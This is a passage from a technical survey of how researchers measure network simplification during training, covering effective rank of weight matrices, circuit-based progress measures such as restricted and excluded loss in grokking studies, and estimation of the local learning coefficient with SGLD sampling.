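Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values of weight matrices, rather than activations, in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and effective rank fell in nearly every matrix. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further, and very strong decay made all the singular values collapse.

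When networks were trained on 30% of the modular addition table, low-rank weights accompanied grokking, although researchers dispute which comes first. Neither appeared without weight decay. But when the training set covered 90% of the table, a network without weight decay generalized and reached a low effective rank, though its weights had a much higher norm than those of the grokked network.

Decoupled weight decay can't lower effective rank by itself, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor and leaves their shares of the total unchanged. Halving the values 4, 2, 1 and 1 gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank is still 3.36. Any drop also depends on the gradient of the loss. If the gradient restores the two largest values to 4 and 2 because the network relies on them, but leaves the others at 0.5, the effective rank falls to 2.87. Yunis and colleagues suggest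 a similar explanation, in which decay removes directions that do little to lower the loss.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports an extreme case from the Dyck task. At the start, the three largest singular values of an attention matrix were about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one run with weight decay, the largest was still 1.24 after 20,000 steps, but the second had fallen below 0.001. In runs without weight decay, the largest values stayed close together.

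Yunis and colleagues found that a network trained on correct image labels had lower-rank middle layers than one that had memorized random labels, although both reached zero training error. But *Spectral Entropy Collapse* found that the entropy of activations also fell in MLPs that never grokked, so low rank isn't enough for generalization, and these results don't establish that lower rank improves it.

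A better test is to lower the rank deliberately. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) does this by penalizing the sum of the singular values, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of their squares. The new penalty reduces small and large values at the same rate, so it can eliminate the small ones. For example, subtracting 1 from each of 4, 2, 1 and 1 leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0, with an effective rank of 1.75. On handwritten digits with 60% of the training labels replaced at random, the method beat ordinary weight decay by 17.78 percentage points on clean test data. That is good evidence that limiting rank can hinder memorizing wrong labels, but it doesn't show that falling rank causes grokking. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) found that a rank penalty can speed up grokking, but the paper says its experiments need more random seeds and don't establish a causal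 link.

### Choices that change the answer

The weights and activations of the same layer can have different effective ranks. A weight matrix that passes on all 128 of its inputs unchanged has an effective rank of 128, but if the inputs in the probe set vary along only one line, its output has an effective rank of 1. The weight measure describes how the layer can transform any input, while the activation measure also depends on which inputs are in the probe set.

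Whether the effective dimension appears to fall can also depend on which layer is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* describes a study in which the rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors, stayed largely stable while the rank of the next layer fell. Someone who logged only the embedding would have missed the change, and averaging the layers would have partly hidden it. Recording every layer separately avoids both problems.

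The probe set should stay the same for all checkpoints, and its mix of classes affects the result. A fully collapsed ten-class layer has an effective rank of 9 on a balanced probe set, but 2 if the set contains only three of the classes. Training and test images can give different results, so it helps to keep a probe set of each.

Dead units, which give the same output for every input, lower the rank of activations without reorganizing the computation. Suppose 64 of a layer's 128 units die and the other 64 vary independently and equally. The effective rank is 64 and the normalized entropy is 0.86, although the live units use every direction available to them. The weight matrix may still have a high rank, because the dead units can keep their incoming weights. Logging the number of live units alongside the rank helps distinguish a drop caused by dead units from one caused by reorganization.

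Measuring rank at a single checkpoint can also be misleading. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* compared networks held at slightly different weight norms. At grokking, two of them had embeddings with effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still at 42 but the second had fallen to 12. Switching to participation ratio doesn't avoid the problem. The rank needs to level off before it can be treated as a property of the finished network, and even then it may fall again. In one group of runs, it held steady at about 22 after grokking, then dropped to about 4.

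### Small directions can still matter

Removing the small directions of a layer can change the network's output even when the layer has a low effective rank. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 100 and 1, and the next multiplies the results by 0.01 and 1. Together they return both inputs unchanged. The first layer has an effective rank of only 1.06, but removing its smaller direction would erase the second input.

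Real networks differ in how well they tolerate the removal of small singular values. Yunis and colleagues removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's, without retraining, and their networks performed nearly as well as before. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports that networks that had learned several tasks stopped working properly when researchers removed the small singular values, even though training had moved along only a few main directions.

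The direct test is to keep only the k largest singular values of a matrix, measure the test accuracy, and find the smallest k that preserves, say, 99% of it. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows whether the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy falls during training. Truncating the matrices both one at a time and all together is best, since small errors in separate layers can add up. In Mehendale and Chopra's network, the effective rank fell but the k found by this test did not.

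## Measuring circuits and their sparsity

Unlike a norm or an effective rank, a circuit measure requires researchers to understand how the network computes its output. But it can separate the part of the network that follows a general rule from the part that stores training answers. The clearest example is still the modular addition network studied by Nanda and colleagues, who worked out nearly all of its algorithm.

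### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and gets the answer from their sum. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, P is the modulus and k is a whole-number frequency.

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The sum 8 + 6 then takes three steps:

1. The embedding turns 8 into 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 into 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0.
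2. The middle layers combine these values using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, the right answer.

The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, which is close to the right answer's 1. A second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so the right answer again scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. When the network adds the two sets of scores, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

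Nanda and colleagues' main network, with P = 113, used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five matching cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Whatever the network computed outside this circuit was therefore slightly harmful by the end of training.

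### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Restricted loss measures how well the network performs with the general circuit alone. For each possible answer, the logits on all 12,769 questions form a 113-by-113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues kept the constant term and the 20 terms for the key frequencies, set the rest to zero and computed the loss.

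Excluded loss measures how well the network does without the general circuit. It is the loss on the training questions after the key frequencies are removed from the logits and everything else is kept. If it is low, the network can answer those questions without the general circuit, presumably from memory.

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over the frequencies. If the n frequencies have strengths x₁ to xₙ, then

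G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

G is 0 when all the strengths are equal. A matrix that used five of 56 frequencies equally and no others would have G = 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed G for the embedding and for the combined matrix that turns the last hidden layer into logits.

They then ran these measures on checkpoints from the whole run, which they divided into three phases.

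| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Flat |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The training loss is flat through both circuit formation and cleanup, but the test loss is flat only until cleanup begins. Both are therefore flat for 8,000 epochs, while the excluded loss rises because the network depends more and more on the general circuit, even for questions it had already memorized. The circuit is in place well before the test loss falls, but the network still answers test questions badly because the memorizing part adds logits that are wrong for unseen questions. This continues until weight decay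 removes the memorizing part.

The apparent timing of simplification depends on the measure. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, but the Gini coefficient rose mostly during cleanup.

Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times, and each network ended up using its own set of three or four frequencies. The measures therefore show that a network is making progress, but not when its test loss will fall. Nanda and colleagues say they have no threshold for predicting this.

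A network trained without weight decay provides a useful check. Its test loss never fell, and its excluded loss never rose.

The Gini coefficient is less dependable, because a network can evidently generalize on this task without a sparse embedding. The networks trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay reached test accuracies of about 99.6% or more, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 with weight decay.

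### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Counting the neurons a network needs requires less prior knowledge than Fourier analysis does. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, did this for sparse parity. Their network received 40 inputs, each +1 or −1, and had to return the product of three of them, but which three was not specified. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

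At each checkpoint, neurons were removed in order from smallest incoming weights to largest. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of remaining neurons that matches the full network's answer on every input in a chosen set. This subnetwork was dense during memorization, then shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Counting its neurons requires only training data, so the count can be used to detect grokking without a test set, but it did not predict grokking in advance.

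They also traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. Until shortly before grokking, these neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Their average norm then grew rapidly while that of the others slowly shrank. A total weight norm combines these opposite changes. At grokking, the sparse subnetwork began to reproduce the full network's test answers by itself, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

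The final networks were small, but none of the runs found a network with four neurons, which is enough to solve the task. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three inputs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a working network with six. They speculate that training finds versions of these two designs.

The dense subnetwork does more than memorize. In a separate experiment on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance. It matched the share of test questions that were training questions with the two numbers swapped, so the network had probably learned that a + b = b + a. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

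In a ReLU network, scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor can change its rank by incoming norm without changing its effect. Ranking neurons by the product of their incoming and outgoing norms avoids this problem, because the rescaling leaves the product unchanged.

Removing the memorizing and generalizing parts separately is a stronger test of whether they are distinct. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition with wrong answers for 35% of the training questions. Without regularization, the networks memorized the wrong answers and still answered nearly all test questions correctly. The researchers took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights and computed the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is 1 divided by the participation ratio of the frequencies' shares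 of the total squared strength. The IPR is high when a neuron's weights follow a single wave and low when they mix many frequencies. The neurons formed two groups. When the researchers removed the neurons with the lowest IPR, the network stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but kept its high test accuracy. Removing those with the highest IPR lowered test accuracy, but the network still gave the memorized wrong answers.

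With enough weight decay, the low-IPR neurons almost disappeared. Training accuracy then dropped to about 65%, because the network answered the mislabeled questions correctly. This kind of cleanup is therefore clearly visible in the training loss when many labels are wrong. Batch normalization produced a similar improvement by reducing the low-IPR neurons' influence on the output. It left the neurons in place, so counting neurons by IPR would have missed the change.

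### From addition to other groups

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found that the rotation algorithm for addition belongs to a much larger family of algorithms. The researchers trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence and undone. One example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must return the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both in turn.

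These networks represent each element a as a matrix ρ(a) and compute the product ρ(a)ρ(b). They score each possible answer c by the trace of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are two-dimensional rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Each frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network therefore corresponds to one choice of ρ, which mathematicians call a representation.

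The main network learned the rearrangements of five objects. It used two of the six nontrivial irreducible representations, which are the basic representations from which all others can be built. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the network learned it at around epoch 250. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the network learned it at around epoch 50,000. Chughtai and colleagues redefined restricted and excluded loss using these two representations in place of the key frequencies. The same three phases appeared, although they partly overlapped. The restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, and the test loss fell during cleanup.

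They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two kinds of network and four seeds for each. All the networks used this type of algorithm, but which representations appeared, how many, and in what order varied between seeds. A measure built around one network's representations may therefore fail on another. Tracking every possible representation is safer. Nanda and colleagues describe a version of this for addition, in which they compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the largest value.

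The analysis also missed part of the circuit in some networks. In transformers that learned addition modulo 118, keeping only the identified circuit raised the average loss from less than 0.000001 to 0.255.

### Hierarchical structure in language tasks

Researchers can test which of two rules a network has learned for language, even though there is no exact algorithm to compare it with. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, used training data that fitted both a hierarchical rule, based on how phrases nest, and a simpler rule that ignores nesting. To turn "The dog that can bark has slept" into a question, a speaker of English moves "has", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A network that always moves the first auxiliary would produce "Can the dog that bark has slept?" In simpler sentences the first auxiliary is also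 the main one, so both rules give the same question.

Researchers trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on forming questions, choosing verb forms and closing nested brackets, with 10 seeds for each depth. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off early. At that point, average accuracy on sentences that required the hierarchical rule was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs. With much longer training, it reached around 80%, and several networks became nearly perfect. Earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and concluded that transformers couldn't learn the rule. Networks of intermediate depth usually learned it, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did.

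Murty and colleagues compared three internal measures on the two English tasks, computing them every 3,000 steps:

| Measure | During training | Highest at the depth that generalized best? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, divided by the number of layers | Rose at every depth | No |
| Attention sparsity (how narrowly each word draws on other words) | Rose at every depth | No |
| Tree-structuredness | Rose at every depth | Yes |

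Tree-structuredness measures how closely the best-fitting binary tree approximates the network's computation on each sentence. Calculating it requires no test set and no knowledge of which components perform the computation, but researchers have to suspect in advance that trees matter.

The result supports using tree-structuredness to choose between depths, though the comparison covered only three depths for each task. It is weaker evidence that the score can predict late generalization within a run, because the score also rose in networks that never generalized. Even in those networks, the best-fitting trees came to resemble correct English syntax.

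### The procedure and its limits

The same approach can be applied to a new model in four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and find the parts of the final checkpoint that produce it, by removing parts or swapping their activations between inputs.
2. Check that the behaviour survives when only those parts remain and fails when they are missing.
3. Define a restricted loss, an excluded loss and a count of the parts.
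4. Compute all three at every saved checkpoint, and repeat the calculation with random parts of the same number and type as a control.

This procedure requires knowing the finished circuit first, and if a run hasn't generalized yet, its latest checkpoint may not contain that circuit. Analysing a network by hand also takes a lot of work, and the resulting measures apply to a single task.

A measure derived from the final circuit can also miss an earlier circuit that did the same job, or a circuit for a behaviour that nobody examined. If the earlier circuit works well and a different one later replaces it, the measure will make it look as if the network is slowly learning a skill it already has.

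Even a well-chosen measure may give little warning before the test loss falls. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers had the same parity, and adapted restricted loss to this rule. In four runs, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and started to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss.

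### Finding the circuit at every checkpoint

Searching for the circuit separately at each checkpoint avoids relying on the final checkpoint. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. After "The key to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "is" to "are". The study covers one model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million.

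The basic measure is the agreement gap, the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. A set of neurons is necessary to the extent that replacing their activations with averages shrinks the gap. It is sufficient to the extent that giving the neurons their activations from the matching sentence with "keys" reverses the gap. In one test on the final billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.48. Replacing a small circuit's activations with averages reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%, necessary.

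At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject noun by their estimated effect on the gap. They then found k₅₀, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The larger model's accuracy was already 99.0% at step 2,000 of 143,000. After that, k₅₀ tended to fall until about halfway through training, while accuracy stayed roughly level.

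The decline was uneven. In the larger model, k₅₀ was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These are interpolated estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two. In two of the ten smaller runs, k₅₀ rose sharply when the training loss spiked.

The circuit also came to rely on different attention heads. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. A measure based on the final circuit would have missed much of the circuit in use at step 2,000. The simpler circuit was not more accurate, since the larger model's final accuracy was 94.8%. These results concern a plateau in agreement accuracy, not in the training loss.

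Automated searches make it easier to repeat the analysis. *MINAR* (2026) applies one to a graph neural network, which works on points and the links between them. The network was trained to imitate the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. The search found a circuit with 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and one with 31 at epoch 2,000, while the loss barely changed, from 0.0578 to 0.0565. By epoch 3,000 it found the final circuit, which had 10 connections.

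Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar contraction in a 48-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, using a method that doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm. They moved each attention head's activations from one question to another and measured how far the logits shifted towards the second question's answer. At step 1,000, influential heads were scattered through all the layers. By step 100,000, they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and skipping the heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy. The experiment used only four checkpoints, so it can't show whether this concentration came before generalization. The network also had far more layers than the task needs, so it could stop using many of them.

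### Measures that need no circuit

The feature-separation measures of Chou and colleagues require no task-specific analysis, but they are harder to interpret than restricted or excluded loss, which are defined in terms of a known algorithm.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, instead measured synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly beyond what its members carry separately. Synergy peaked early in networks that later grokked, but not in those whose weight decay was too strong for grokking. They call for statistical tests and experiments on more models before anyone relies on this early peak. They also had to merge 250 neurons into 10 clusters to keep the calculation manageable.

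Instead of measuring restricted loss, Lin and Wang disturbed the training run. They started ten branches from each of many checkpoints, raised or lowered the weight decay by different amounts for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded when each branch generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to how soon the branch generalized. Later, larger increases consistently made branches generalize sooner, and larger decreases made them generalize later. On the even-or-odd task, this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, while the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau.

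That is much earlier than the 50 epochs of warning that restricted loss gives, but the two figures aren't comparable as forecasts. Anyone who knows the rule can compute restricted loss as soon as a checkpoint is saved. The ordering becomes visible only after the branches have generalized, and mapping it in one example run took 3,310 branches.

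## Measuring loss-landscape geometry: the local learning coefficient

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) using only the loss and its gradient, so unlike circuit measures, it requires no knowledge of what the network computes. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter values give the same function. However, estimating the LLC requires a sampling procedure whose settings can affect the estimate as much as a real change in the network.

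### Volume instead of curvature

Take a minimum w* of the loss L, and consider the nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than a small tolerance ε. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance does, and close to the minimum it approximately follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. At some minima the formula also contains a power of ln(1/ε), which doesn't affect λ.

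For L = w², the values of w within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. For L = w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the range from ±0.1 to ±0.01 for w², but only from ±0.32 to ±0.1 for w⁴. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives several similar examples.

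| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Second derivatives at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100w² | 1/2 | 200 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 0 and 0 |

Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley ten times narrower at every tolerance, but the exponent stays the same, so the LLC doesn't measure steepness. It does distinguish the last two rows, where every second derivative is zero. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is quadratic in all d directions, the LLC is d/2, and it falls by 1/2 for each direction that stops affecting the loss. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count.

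In the model f(x) = uvx, the zero-loss settings (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both have an LLC of 1/2, because each has one quadratic direction and one free direction. The LLC is the same at both even though the norm and sharpness are lower at (1, 1). It also does not change under the rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues, which can make a ReLU network look arbitrarily sharp. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the LLC stays the same under very general changes of coordinates.

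Under this definition, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting that accurate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the LLC to description length.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Exact values are rare. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that finding one generally takes mathematical work specific to the model, and derives upper bounds instead. For a trained network, researchers disturb the parameters at random around the checkpoint and measure how much the loss rises on average:

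LLC estimate = nβ × (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the disturbance avoids high loss. E stands for the average over settings w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The second term keeps w close to the checkpoint, and a larger γ keeps it closer. The standard choice of β is 1/ln n. With n = 1,000,000, that gives nβ ≈ 72,400, so an average loss rise of 0.001 means an LLC of about 72.

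The one-parameter examples show why this works. Without the γ term, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for L = w² and 1/(4nβ) for L = w⁴, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

The usual way to draw the settings is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start a chain of updates at the checkpoint w*.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch and change the parameters by −(s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], where s is the step size. Then add Gaussian noise with variance s to every parameter.
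3. Record the loss on the batch and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, discarding the early ones if the chain needs time to settle.
4. Run several independent chains and average the recorded losses.
5. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by nβ.

Hoogland and colleagues repeat this at every checkpoint with the same batches and random noise. The curve of estimates over training keeps its shape but becomes smoother.

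### Choosing the settings

The chain doesn't settle before it ends if the step size is too small, and the loss explodes if the step size is too large. The standard temperature makes it harder to find a workable step size for large datasets, because a large nβ multiplies the gradient and forces tiny steps. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues instead set nβ to m/ln m, where m is the number of examples in a batch, which gives 21.7 for batches of 100.

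The localization strength γ involves a harder compromise. If it is too low, the chain can wander off to a better solution, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint. The estimate then becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. If γ is too high, the chain hardly moves in the flatter directions, and the estimate misses them. For a direction in which the loss has second derivative h, the formulas above give a contribution of

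½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

This is close to 1/2 only if nβh is much larger than γ. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate for the uv model is about 0.49 at (10, 0.1) and 0.23 at (1, 1), although the true LLC is 1/2 at both points. A training run that moved from the first point to the second would appear to lose about half its complexity. In layers that feed a normalization layer, a tenfold increase in the weights reduces the second derivatives by a factor of 100, so the estimate could also fall there without any change in the function.

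It is therefore worth repeating the estimate with a lower γ. If the fall shrinks towards nothing while the chains stay stable, it was mostly a change in curvature. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, scanned for settings around which the estimate barely changed. The settings that worked differed a lot between models:

| | Language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | List-sorting transformer (Urdshals and Urdshals) |
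|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 | 82 |
| Step size s | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Localization γ | 100 | 13.3 | 56 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 | 60,000 |

Sampler settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so tuning should include checkpoints from the whole run. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss along a chain has large spikes, doesn't level off or is significantly autocorrelated, or if separate chains level off at different values. The paper leaves open how robust this selection is.

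Deep linear networks provide a better check because their exact LLCs are known. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter gave better estimates than plain SGLD. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reached the same conclusion and used the known LLCs to choose its sampler settings. A sampler that passes this test may still give wrong estimates for a transformer, whose exact LLC is unknown.

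The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when γ was high enough, but it is still unclear why the method works away from a minimum. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the order of the estimates more than their values. A fall in the estimate from 170 to 114 therefore supports the claim that the network became more degenerate more strongly than the claim that it lost exactly 112 effective parameters.

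Estimating the LLC takes considerable compute. Training Hoogland and colleagues' language model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, and estimating the LLC over the whole run took about 200 hours. Each estimate used 4,000 sampling steps, so estimates for 12 or 13 checkpoints took roughly as much compute as the 50,000 training steps. With fewer sampling chains, the estimates for a whole run took about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip, compared with 1.5 hours for training. The number of sampling steps shouldn't need to grow with the model, so the compute per checkpoint rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

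### Simplification in a regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues found the clearest falls in a 51,717-parameter transformer trained on linear regression problems. Each input contained up to eight pairs (x, y), where x was a list of four random numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. These weights differed between inputs, so the network had to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. This is a simple form of in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the input without changing any parameters.

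Training ran for 500,000 steps on fresh data, without weight decay or dropout. The researchers divided the run wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages, LR1 to LR5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to predict zero whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
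| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Normalization weights began to collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

Across LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier gain, while the loss fell by only 0.12. The loss fell by 0.42 per doubling of training steps in LR2 and by about 0.04 per doubling in each of the last three stages. The loss curve therefore shows a change at step 40,000, but it does not show that the network kept simplifying until step 320,000 and then stopped.

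Repeating the estimates with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, so the difference between two independent estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.9. The fall in LR4 is over seven times this and the fall in LR3 about twice, but the small rise in LR5 could be noise. Training with five different seeds produced the same five stages each time, so the fall in LR3 is less likely to be noise than a single run would suggest.

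#### What collapsed

The last normalization layer multiplies each of 64 signals by a trainable scale factor. During LR3 and LR4, most of these factors and many unembedding weights went to zero. By the end, the network computed its prediction from a handful of the signals. In LR4, scale factors also shrank in earlier normalization layers, most of all in the one before the first attention layer.

This should lower the LLC, because when a scale factor and the matching bias are both zero, the unembedding weights that receive the signal can take any value without changing the output. Other parts of the network collapsed too. The embedding nearly lost one of its five directions, and some attention heads (components that copy information from one position to another) began to attend to fixed positions regardless of content.

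Hoogland and colleagues can't say how much of the fall these changes explain. The true LLC falls only if the weights reach exactly zero, but a direction counts as free in an estimate when nβh is small compared with γ. The estimate is therefore best read as a count of the directions the sampler can detect.

Training used no weight decay, so something else must have driven the collapse. Noise and large steps are the obvious candidates, since the noise in y persisted and the learning rate kept rising until step 250,000. Nobody has tested this with branches.

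#### Worse answers on large inputs

As the network simplified, it got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, where x was drawn with more than about three times the variance used in training. It kept improving on unusually large regression weights.

Training did little to preserve the lost ability because extreme inputs were so rare. The chance that the 32 numbers in a full input have a mean square three times the usual level is less than one in a million. At most about 70 of the 128 million training inputs would have been that extreme. A test set drawn the same way wouldn't reveal the problem either. A simpler network isn't necessarily more robust, so when the LLC falls during a loss plateau, it is worth testing the checkpoints from before and after the fall on rare inputs.

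#### What the second derivatives missed

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Both measures began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise at about step 120,000, just before the LLC's steepest fall. Someone who watched only sharpness would have concluded that the network was becoming more complex during LR4.

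The disagreement makes the fall in LR4 more convincing. If the estimate had only been tracking curvature, as it does in the uv example, it should have risen. This isn't conclusive, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the trace, so many weaker directions could have flattened without changing it much.

### A weaker fall in a language model

The same paper applied the method to a two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters, trained with a small amount of weight decay for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens.

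| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or more tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

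The LLC fell only in LM3, and only by 1.57 after rising by 48.9. This stage appeared in all five training runs, so the fall is probably real. But it isn't an example of simplification on a plateau, because the loss fell by 0.18 while the number of steps grew by less than a third. This rate, 0.47 per doubling of steps, is slightly faster than in the stages on either side.

During LM3, attention heads in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token. In LM4, second-layer heads called induction heads used the first-layer heads' output to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what had followed it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the local learning coefficient may come from interactions between heads, but they didn't examine it further. A one-layer model had a similar unexplained fall between steps 400 and 900.

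### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network can hide opposite changes in its parts, just as an average loss can. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced refined versions of the LLC. One lets the sampler vary only the weights of a chosen component, such as an attention head. Another keeps all the weights free but computes the loss on different data. The two can be combined to estimate how much a particular head matters for a particular kind of text.

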